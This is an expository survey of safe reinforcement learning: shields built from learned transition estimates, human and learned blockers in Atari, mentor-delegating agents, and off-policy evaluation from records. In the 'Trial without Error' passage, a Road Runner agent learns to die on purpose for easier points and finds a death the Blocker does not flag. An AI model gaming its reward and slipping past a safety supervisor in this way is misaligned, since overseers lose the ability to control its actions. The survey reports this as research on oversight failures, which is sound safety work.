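Brorholt and colleagues study the harder case in which the agent collects the data itself, in an environment where it can do damage. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and that the agent starts each episode in the same state.

Their algorithm begins with no data and computes an initial model and shield. The agent then trains for 1,000 episodes while the algorithm counts every transition. The algorithm uses these counts to compute a better model and a new shield, and the cycle repeats. As the intervals narrow, the shield should block fewer harmless actions.

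The default version uses "linearly updating intervals", which shrink as data come in but have no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues compared it with wider intervals that contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, and with a method that uses a single estimate for each probability. They tried both kinds of interval with a robust shield and with an optimistic one. The baselines were an unshielded agent that received a penalty for each violation and an agent with an "oracle" shield that used the true probabilities. They tested 21 configurations and ran each one 100 times.

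The default shield is robust, with a 5% risk limit and a look-ahead of 100 steps. The table gives the average results of the final policies in the five simulated environments. The rewards are on different scales, so they can't be compared between rows.

| Environment | Task and danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a safe height difference from a plane that climbs and descends at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
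| Antlion | Walk around a predator to a goal, at the risk of slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | 8.27 | 4.0% |

In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield did. The unshielded agent was generally less safe. In the gravity environment, its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty.

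The aircraft result exceeds the 5% limit. In that environment, the other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield relied mostly on its fallback. False pessimism also made the agent less safe. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The intervals on other routes stayed wide, so a robust shield rated those routes as worse and kept the agent on the familiar one, even though a safer one may have existed. Brorholt and colleagues note that an optimistic shield lets the agent look for alternatives until it has evidence against them.

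In the gravity environment, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 with the oracle shield, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. It earned only 8.27 with the adaptive shield at nearly the same level of risk, so most of the difference in reward comes from not knowing the probabilities.

How often the shield is updated also matters. When Brorholt and colleagues updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the antlion agent's reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and its share of unsafe episodes rose to 9.7%. In the gravity environment, more frequent updates made the agent safer but cut its reward to −2.32. They give no general explanation. Possibly, every action looks about equally unsafe before the first update, so the fallback permits most of them and the agent explores widely. An early update would end this phase while there is still little data. But the sinkholes agent earned more with frequent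 updates, so no schedule was best in every environment.

### How far ahead to look

The crossroads environment tests whether a shield can handle delayed danger. The agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. Without a shield, it takes the dangerous road and earns a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of episodes are unsafe. With the default shield, it takes the safe road and earns 5.12 with no unsafe episodes. The shield cuts the reward by almost half, but the danger it avoids in this environment is real.

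This protection depends entirely on the look-ahead, as the results for two of the environments show:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

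At the crossroads, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead is no better than no shield. The dangerous road passes the shield's 5% test, presumably because most of the danger lies in the last 25 steps. Looking 100 steps ahead covers the whole road.

In the gravity results, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 100 reduces unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5% but also removes most of the remaining reward. A robust shield assumes the worst at every step, so when it looks far ahead, even modest uncertainty can make a harmless route look dangerous.

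### Letting exploration ignore the shield

Brorholt and colleagues found that even after many episodes, the program may never learn the true probabilities and so may never produce the best possible shield. A robust shield blocks actions that have often caused harm, but it also blocks actions with so little data that their risk could be almost anything. Blocking an action prevents the program from collecting new data on it, so an action blocked for lack of data may stay blocked even if it is perfectly safe. A better learning algorithm for the agent cannot correct this, because the overestimate of risk is in the shield.

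Their remedy is to force exploration with the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability ε = 0.05, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. Otherwise, it takes the best permitted action.

Brorholt and colleagues compared this with a version that picks its random actions only from the permitted set. The restricted agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments this made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route was good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, the unrestricted agent found more promising routes that the restricted agent missed.

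The drawback is that the shield no longer protects the agent during training. In a 100-step episode, the agent has only about a 0.6% chance of making no random choices. Some random choices are harmless, but the agent can still pick an action already known from the data to be deadly. The percentages of unsafe episodes in the tables don't include this danger because they describe the final policies.

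Brorholt and colleagues accept some violations because they aim only to keep the number low. That is reasonable for an ant that returns to the start after each episode. But the original plant never resets, and a constant ε would eventually make the controller use the blocked setting B, so a shield would hardly protect the vessel.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest two improvements. The designer could begin with an optimistic shield and tighten it gradually, or could steer the random choices towards states and actions with few data. Steering would at least save the agent from repeating trials whose danger is already clear. But an untried action would still need dozens of harmless trials, all without protection, before a robust shield with a 5% limit would permit it.

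## Asking a mentor instead of trying

An agent that tries a blocked action to gather data for its shield cannot tell how the trial will end, but someone else may know. If an engineer understands the vessel, the plant controller can let the engineer choose a setting, observe the choice and learn from the result. This is called delegation, and the trusted person or system the agent asks is its mentor.

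The engineer may choose setting B in a good plant, where the reward of 1 per step then corrects the controller's false belief, but does not choose B in a bad plant. The two-worlds argument therefore no longer applies.

A controller that asked the engineer what to do at every step would be exactly as safe as the engineer, but the engineer would still have to make every decision. Most work on delegation therefore tries to match the mentor's results while asking less and less often.

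### Demonstrating and blocking

A mentor can take over and show the agent what to do, or a supervisor can let the agent choose and block only its worst choices. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the second approach on three Atari games.

A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours (the paper gives 4.5 hours in some places). Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training, with the game running at normal speed.

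Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level. The player can avoid each of these events at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game.

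Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate deaths.

One difficulty in Road Runner was that the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because the game then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for the Coyote to kill it in the top right corner, which the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. Retraining the Blocker after 20 minutes of corrections to its training labels cut the deaths it let through to a twentieth.

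Large penalties alone did not stop agents from causing catastrophes. When nobody blocked them, they kept causing them throughout the experiment. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was. Its estimate drifted as it went on learning, and it had to enter the zone again to correct the estimate.

The main obstacle to using this method more widely is the human labour it requires. The supervisor's total time is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of examples the Blocker needs. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that has already learned to avoid the zone attempts to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly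 ledges in many different rooms, the estimate is at least a year.

Blocking also does little about false pessimism, because a supervisor can respond only to what the agent proposes. A controller that wrongly rates B as too dangerous never proposes it, so it never learns that the supervisor would have allowed B. A mentor who takes over can use B without waiting for the controller to propose it.

The two roles also require different knowledge. A supervisor has to recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, while a mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking where the supervisor can recognise the danger, because it interferes least with an agent that is doing well. They doubt that supervisors can do this in many complex environments. A person may never carry out a long, deadly sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar,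 yet still fail to see the danger when a machine begins it.

### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to its mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to the policies its mentor might follow. On most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action.

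It defers more often when it expects to learn more. Let I(m, k) be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. Information here means the change in its beliefs about the environment and the mentor. Once Mentee has a long enough history, the probability that it defers is

$$q=\sum_{m\ge 1}w_m\sum_{0\le k<m}\min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta\,I(m,k)}{m}\right),\qquad w_m=\frac{1}{m^3+m^2},$$

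where η sets how eager it is to learn. Over all pairs of m and k, the weights w_m add up to 1, so q never exceeds 1. The formula includes earlier estimates because some lessons take several steps. If ten steps with the mentor looked worthwhile at the start, the chance of deferring stays above zero for all ten, so Mentee sometimes sees the whole demonstration.

With probability 1, the chance that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and the value of its policy is eventually at least as high as that of the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, and that it does not plan ever further ahead.

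The chance of deferring tends to zero because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring at some fixed rate, it would have to keep gaining information forever. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor would collect, and it can also predict the results of its own policy. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would switch to it.

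The experiment used a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap and a 20% chance of containing a dispenser. A trap gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it, and a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, who wandered past the dispensers without stopping. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Deferring reduced its reward somewhat, because the mentor led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

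This demonstrates the principle well, but in an easy setting. The mentor had a perfect map of the dangers, and the agent started with a list of everything a cell could contain.

### Why Mentee can still cause a catastrophe

The mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee makes all its other choices alone. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may generalise badly and be destroyed while trying to collect reward.

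In the plant example, suppose Mentee has a credence of 0.6 that the plant is good. B then has a higher expected reward than A, so Mentee uses B whenever it does not defer. Watching the engineer first would not help, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. Even if the engineer avoids B for a thousand steps, Mentee learns nothing about the vessel from this, and its credence stays at 0.6.

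The guarantee of mentor-level reward survives the crack, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over the same cracked vessel.

### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that starts from the same kind of beliefs but avoids this failure. At each step, the agent lists possible environments from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed environments.

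The agent decides whether to ask by drawing one environment and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculating what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also defers if every plan it has would yield nothing in the worst case.

With β at 0.95 and a credence of 0.6 in the good plant, both plants are on the controller's list. Setting B is worth 0 in the bad plant, so the controller runs A. Sometimes it draws the good plant and an engineer who uses B, and then it may ask the engineer. If the engineer uses B, the controller learns which plant it is running. If the engineer keeps choosing A, policies that use B become less probable and the controller gradually stops asking.

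Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from wherever it is, and the chance that it defers tends to zero. It also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Take any event E that has never happened, such as a cracked vessel. Subject to a technical condition on how hard the event is to compute, the chance that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

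Here w_E is the probability that the agent initially gives to a particular imagined environment, which behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish it from the real one. If β is high enough, the imagined environment therefore stays on the list, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

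The result is attractive mainly because the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. Nobody can list every way to ruin a complicated machine. In effect, the guarantee turns the fear behind a dogmatic prior into a safety device, and the mentor can remove the fear by setting a precedent.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is 0.04, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9996. If w_E is one in a million, the same limit requires a β within one part in a hundred million of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise w_E by making the agent surer of its environment. They also say the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of environments.

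A very pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. It can still do better than the mentor by choosing well among the actions the mentor does take. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. However high β is, the agent will choose heads on more than half of all steps in the long run.

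### Kosoy's conditions for beating the mentor

Kosoy proves a stronger result about reward. As the learner becomes more farsighted, its average loss compared with following the best possible policy from the start shrinks to zero. This loss includes any reward the learner misses by falling into a trap.

The mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward available in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
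- The advisor takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some fixed ε.

Under the first condition, everything the advisor might do is safe. Under the second, the advisor might take the best action, even if only rarely. The learner can therefore treat the advisor's behaviour as a list of safe actions and search it for the best one. For example, if two harmless machines pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average and the advisor plays the better one only 1% of the time, the advisor earns about 0.504 per round, while the learner can come close to 0.9. When every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

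Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor might take this action under all of them, the learner goes ahead. If the advisor would never take it under even one of them, the learner delegates the step.
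3. It updates its beliefs from the new state and, if it delegated, from the advisor's choice. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

Each delegation is informative because the hypotheses make different predictions about what the advisor will do. If the advisor takes the doubtful action, that refutes every hypothesis that ruled it out; otherwise, those hypotheses gain some support. The learner has a limited amount to find out, so it needs only a limited number of delegations. When its horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

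A learner that discards unlikely hypotheses accepts a small, calculated risk of discarding the true one. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and settings chosen in advance for a particular discount factor. The bound on the loss grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so a long list makes the guarantee weak.

### Minimising the chance of catastrophe

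In the open world, it is hard to find a list of hypotheses that contains the truth. Plaut and colleagues don't need one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, because their agent learns only what the mentor would do and doesn't model its environment.

At each step, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray or a set of gauge readings, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor names an action and the agent takes it. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance that action y_t avoids catastrophe for input x_t, and the agent tries to maximise the product

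$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. It never observes these payoffs. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, so a regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's.

Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink, which is too weak when some actions are catastrophic. If an agent runs an extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 steps, its average loss is small, but its chance of surviving is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

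### Local generalization

The agent will rarely see the same input twice, so it needs some way to apply an old answer to a new case. Plaut and colleagues rely on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's safe choices carry over to similar situations. If π^m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

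Both payoffs are for the present input x, one from the action the mentor would choose for x and the other from the action the mentor chose for x′. If L is 0.5, reusing the mentor's action from an input 0.1 away adds at most 0.05 to the risk.

The paper's example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore it, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description that simply records the size, but it could still hold for one that places the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L or construct this description, but it must be told how far a new input is from its nearest relevant precedent.

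The assumption resembles SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, but SafeOpt has to measure a safety margin, while this agent needs only the mentor's choices.

### Why occasional questions are not always enough

Local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor do not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

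The construction has two actions and inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and which one is independent of the other sections. The other action is equally safe at the section's edges, but its payoff falls at rate L towards the middle, where it reaches 1 − L/(2f). Payoffs never change faster than L allows, so local generalization holds. Because both actions are equally safe at each edge, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

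If the agent asks Q questions, Plaut and colleagues set f to about the square root of Q × T. There are then many more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess adds an average risk of L/(4f), and over T steps this makes the regret roughly

$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4f}=\frac{L}{8}\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q}}.$$

If L is 1, an agent that asks 10,000 questions in a million steps faces 100,000 sections and has about a one in three chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks 100,000 questions in 100 million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

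The mentor in this construction follows a rule with no pattern, and the rule becomes more complicated as T grows. Real mentors are presumably more predictable, so the theorem mainly shows that the agent needs a further assumption about how predictable the mentor is.

### An algorithm that asks when a case is unfamiliar

The further assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "use A below some temperature and B above it" have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region of inputs comes up far more often than its size suggests. If an adversary can pick the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the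 temperature rules don't meet.

One part of Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. To detect disagreement, it asks the mentor on a small random fraction of steps. On the other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action.

The other part checks whether the proposal is familiar. It finds the nearest earlier input where this check led the agent to ask the mentor and the mentor answered with the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks instead of acting. This check keeps the harm small for each of the few mistakes that Hedge allows.

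For inputs described by a single number, the number of questions grows as T^(5/6) over T steps, and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million steps. It asks at random on one step in ten, and also whenever the nearest precedent is more than 0.0001 away. It makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, so the regret is about 0.01 when L is 1.

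That is a lot of questions for a single dimension. Plaut and colleagues also require a good mentor. They argue that if nobody can do a job almost safely, perhaps an AI system should not do it either.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent whose only objective is to avoid catastrophe has no incentive to be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets.

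Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, it therefore includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant answers to occasional ones.** Many known algorithms learn to predict the mentor if they see the right answer after every step. The reduction asks on a random fraction of steps and runs such an algorithm on those steps alone. If the fraction is one in ten, the bound on the number of mistakes becomes ten times larger.
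2. **From few mistakes to a low risk of catastrophe.** The familiarity check from the earlier algorithm limits the harm that each mistake can do.
3. **From a low risk of catastrophe to high reward.** This step leaves the algorithm unchanged. If the excess risk is at most R, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward compared with the mentor.

The last step holds because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. Its guarantee must therefore hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that treat a missed opportunity as the catastrophe. This means the agent has to follow the mentor towards good states as well as away from bad ones. The step looks surprising because a controller in a good plant can avoid catastrophe by running A forever and still miss half the reward.

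Plaut and colleagues consider what the mentor would earn in the states the agent visits. This splits the agent's regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would reach and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states it visits. Local generalization of the transition probabilities limits the first loss, and the number of mistakes limits the second, even if rewards change abruptly between similar states.

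If we again ignore constants and logarithms, then in one dimension and over a million steps the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes. When L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the excess risk is at most about 0.032. The lost reward is at most about 32,000, or 0.03 per step.

In general, for n dimensions, both the questions and the lost reward grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The 2026 algorithm asks less often than the 2025 one, but its bound on the excess risk is weaker. The following figures for a million steps leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison:

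| Dimensions | Questions, 2025 | Excess risk, 2025 | Questions, 2026 | Excess risk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor on more than half of all steps, and the bound on its risk is almost useless. This happens because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description of what the agent sees.

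Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must compute exact distances between situations, which amounts to recognising unfamiliar cases perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. It also needs a full view of the state, a known class of policies and a lot of computation. The result still matters because it shows that an agent can earn high reward while asking its mentor less and less often, even when some actions are irreversible and the environment has infinitely many states.

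### What a mentor can teach about a feared action

With any of these methods, a controller can learn that B is safe if the engineer uses it. Someone still has to use B first, but the person who decides to do so knows more about the vessel than the controller does. In the original plant, one question can be enough if the engineer's policy is fixed, as Plaut and colleagues assume, because the plant's state does not change while the controller runs A and so the engineer's answer stays the same.

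Local generalization lets the controller apply what it learns from the engineer to similar cases that nobody has tried. If the engineer uses B at one temperature, the controller can use B at a slightly different temperature, even if it had expected the vessel to crack there.

If the engineer shares the false belief, the controller inherits it. Plaut and colleagues' agent acts only on precedents from the engineer, so it never uses B. Its regret is zero, because the engineer would also have run A forever. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can also run A forever and still meet their guarantees.

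Kosoy's learner has a higher standard to meet, which is achievable if the advisor sometimes uses B when the plant is good. An engineer who is too afraid to use B breaks this condition. Suppose the learner assumes that in a good plant the engineer would use B on 1% of delegated steps. It then treats each delegated step without B as evidence that the plant is not good. Starting from even odds, 459 such steps reduce its credence in the good plant to about 1%. If the plant is good and the engineer's fear is mistaken, the learner becomes nearly certain that a good plant is not good.

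The same link between the advisor and the environment can correct false pessimism before anyone uses B. Suppose engineers who know a vessel is sound sometimes skip the daily leak test, while engineers who know it is weak never do. If the learner's hypotheses include this habit, one skipped test rules out the possibility that the vessel is weak. Under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might use B, so the learner may use it too.

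## Evidence from records, simulations and closed test environments

When an engineer runs setting B, the controller can learn from the record of what happens. If other plants have run B, the controller can also learn from their logs, even those made long before it started, without trying B on its own vessel. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data that a different policy produced.

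### Weighting the records

A plain average over the records can mislead, because people choose their actions for reasons. Suppose a hospital has treated 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, each with either a standard drug or a strong one:

| Patients | Drug | Treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Strong | 10 | 9 |
| Mild | Standard | 90 | 72 |
| Severe | Strong | 80 | 40 |
| Severe | Standard | 20 | 6 |

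Overall, 54% of patients recovered on the strong drug and 71% on the standard one. An agent that compared these averages would avoid the strong drug, even though that drug works better for both mild and severe cases. Its average is lower only because the doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

Importance weighting corrects for this. Let π_b(a | x) be the probability that the doctors gave treatment a to a patient in condition x, and let π(a | x) be the same probability under the policy the agent wants to evaluate. With y_i for the outcome of patient i, the estimate is

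$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

For the policy "always give the strong drug", patients who received the standard drug have a weight of 0. The doctors gave the strong drug to 10% of mild cases, so each of those patients counts 10 times. They gave it to 80% of severe cases, so each of those counts 1.25 times. If y is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

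$$\frac{9\times 10+40\times 1.25}{10\times 10+80\times 1.25}=\frac{140}{200}=0.70.$$

The same calculation for the standard drug gives 0.55. Weighting the records thus corrects the underestimate of the strong drug without a new trial.

The estimate is less precise than you might expect from 200 patients. Each mild case on the strong drug counts as ten people, so one more failure among them would lower the result by 5 percentage points. Policies that cover many steps are even harder to evaluate, because the weights for the steps multiply. If doctors had picked one of two drugs at random every month, only about one patient in 1,024 would have followed any given ten-month plan, and the estimate for that plan would depend entirely on those patients.

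### Overlap

Importance weighting requires overlap, which means that if the new policy π might take an action a in some situation x, the recorded policy π_b must sometimes have taken that action in the same kind of situation. In symbols, π_b(a | x) must be above 0 whenever π(a | x) is.

Suppose the doctors had never given the strong drug to a mild case. Calculating the weight for a mild case given that drug would require dividing by zero, but the program never does this because the records contain no such patient. The formula returns 50%, the recovery rate among severe cases, without any warning that the data on mild cases are missing. The true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 25%, if the drug fails in every mild case, to 75%, if it always works in them. More records from the same doctors would not narrow that range.

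A shared fear creates exactly this gap. If every controller at every plant has avoided setting B, even a century of logs contains no evidence about it. Somebody must have used B at some point, whether by accident, out of ignorance or because an exploration rule required it. (The simpler agents that explore on behalf of later ones would supply such records.)

Even when logs have plenty of overlap, using B may still be a gamble. Suppose 100 similar plants have run B and 40 of their vessels cracked. A controller that gave its own plant a 0.3 probability of being good now has reason to raise that to about 0.6. If lost production is the only harm, the controller should then use B, with a roughly 40% chance of cracking the vessel. The logs help much more if they also describe the vessels. If all 40 cracked vessels had thin walls and none of the others did, the controller can check its own vessel's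 wall before deciding whether to use B.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The weights can correct only for factors in the records. If an unrecorded factor (an unmeasured confounder) influenced both the choice of action and the result, the estimate may be badly wrong even with perfect overlap.

Suppose the engineers at the other plants tapped each vessel with a hammer and ran B only if the vessel sounded solid, but never recorded this. Their logs would show B succeeding every time, and a controller that relied on them would use B on a weak vessel. The bias can also make an action look worse than it is. If doctors give a drug only to patients they consider hopeless, and don't record that judgment, the drug will look useless. An agent that learns from those records will be wrongly pessimistic about the drug, even though the doctors never were.

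An estimate from records applies to the real action only if the records cover similar actions in similar situations, include everything that influenced the choices, and come from a world that still works the same way. Anyone can check coverage by counting the relevant cases. Whether the records omit an influence is usually a matter of judgement, because the data don't show what is missing.

### Estimating harm to individual patients

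Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use importance weighting to evaluate HIV treatments. They are concerned that a treatment with better average results can still leave particular patients worse off. In their opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases medication would have been better for that patient. Surgery at only the first point gives 29 and cuts the harm rate to a quarter.

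One method estimates the harm rate of each recorded action, subtracts a penalty proportional to that rate from the recorded outcome, and then trains a policy on the adjusted records.

The harm rate is difficult to estimate because it depends on how the same patient would fare under each of two treatments, and nobody ever observes both outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation ρ between them. If a new treatment is better than the old one by 1 unit on average, and each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, their formula implies that the new treatment harms 24% of patients when ρ is 0 and about 1% when ρ is 0.9. The same records are compatible with both figures, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

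The HIV data describe 8,916 synthetic patients with monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations. A policy trained without regard to harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With a penalty factor of 5, the harm-aware policy had an estimated outcome between 5.1 and 5.2 and a harm rate between 8% and 11%, depending on ρ. The recorded treatments had a worse outcome than either policy, at 3.3, and a higher harm rate, at 38%.

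These numbers illustrate the method but are weak evidence about HIV treatment, partly because the patients are synthetic. The weights also apply to one month at a time, so they correct for the choice of drug in that month but not for the earlier treatment that shaped the patient's condition. This matters because a new policy would soon lead patients into different conditions. Li and colleagues also approximate the recorded policy by how often each drug combination occurs overall. If they used the same approximation in the weights, the weights would not correct for doctors treating sicker patients differently.

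### Why offline learners assume the worst

A learner that uses such estimates to choose among many actions will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose the records cover twenty useless drugs, each given to two patients who had an even chance of recovering anyway. For about five of the drugs, both patients will have recovered. A learner that can experiment would try one of these five, see it fail and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment, so it discovers the mistake only when it starts treating real patients.

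Trial and error corrects overestimates of an action's value, because the learner tries the action and sees the result. It leaves underestimates in place, because the learner avoids those actions. Offline learning corrects neither kind of error beyond what the records show. When the policy is put to use, the overestimates do the damage, because they lead it to choose bad actions. Offline learners therefore tend to avoid actions that have few or no records.

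*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds on a cautious method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB starts from the baseline policy that produced the records. If an action has too few records in a state, it keeps its baseline probability there. The remaining probability goes to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value. For example, suppose doctors gave drug X to 50% of patients, Y to 40% and Z to 10%, and Z has too few records. The new policy keeps Z at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of X and Y looks better. A drug the doctors never used stays at 0%, even if it would work better.

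SPIBB also preserves the baseline's mistakes, so if Z is deadly, one patient in ten still receives it. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the method assumes the baseline is safe.

### A shield made from old data

Their remedy is to compute a shield from the same records. The designer lists the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that can happen at all, and the program estimates how likely each transition is. Around each estimate it puts a margin of

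$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

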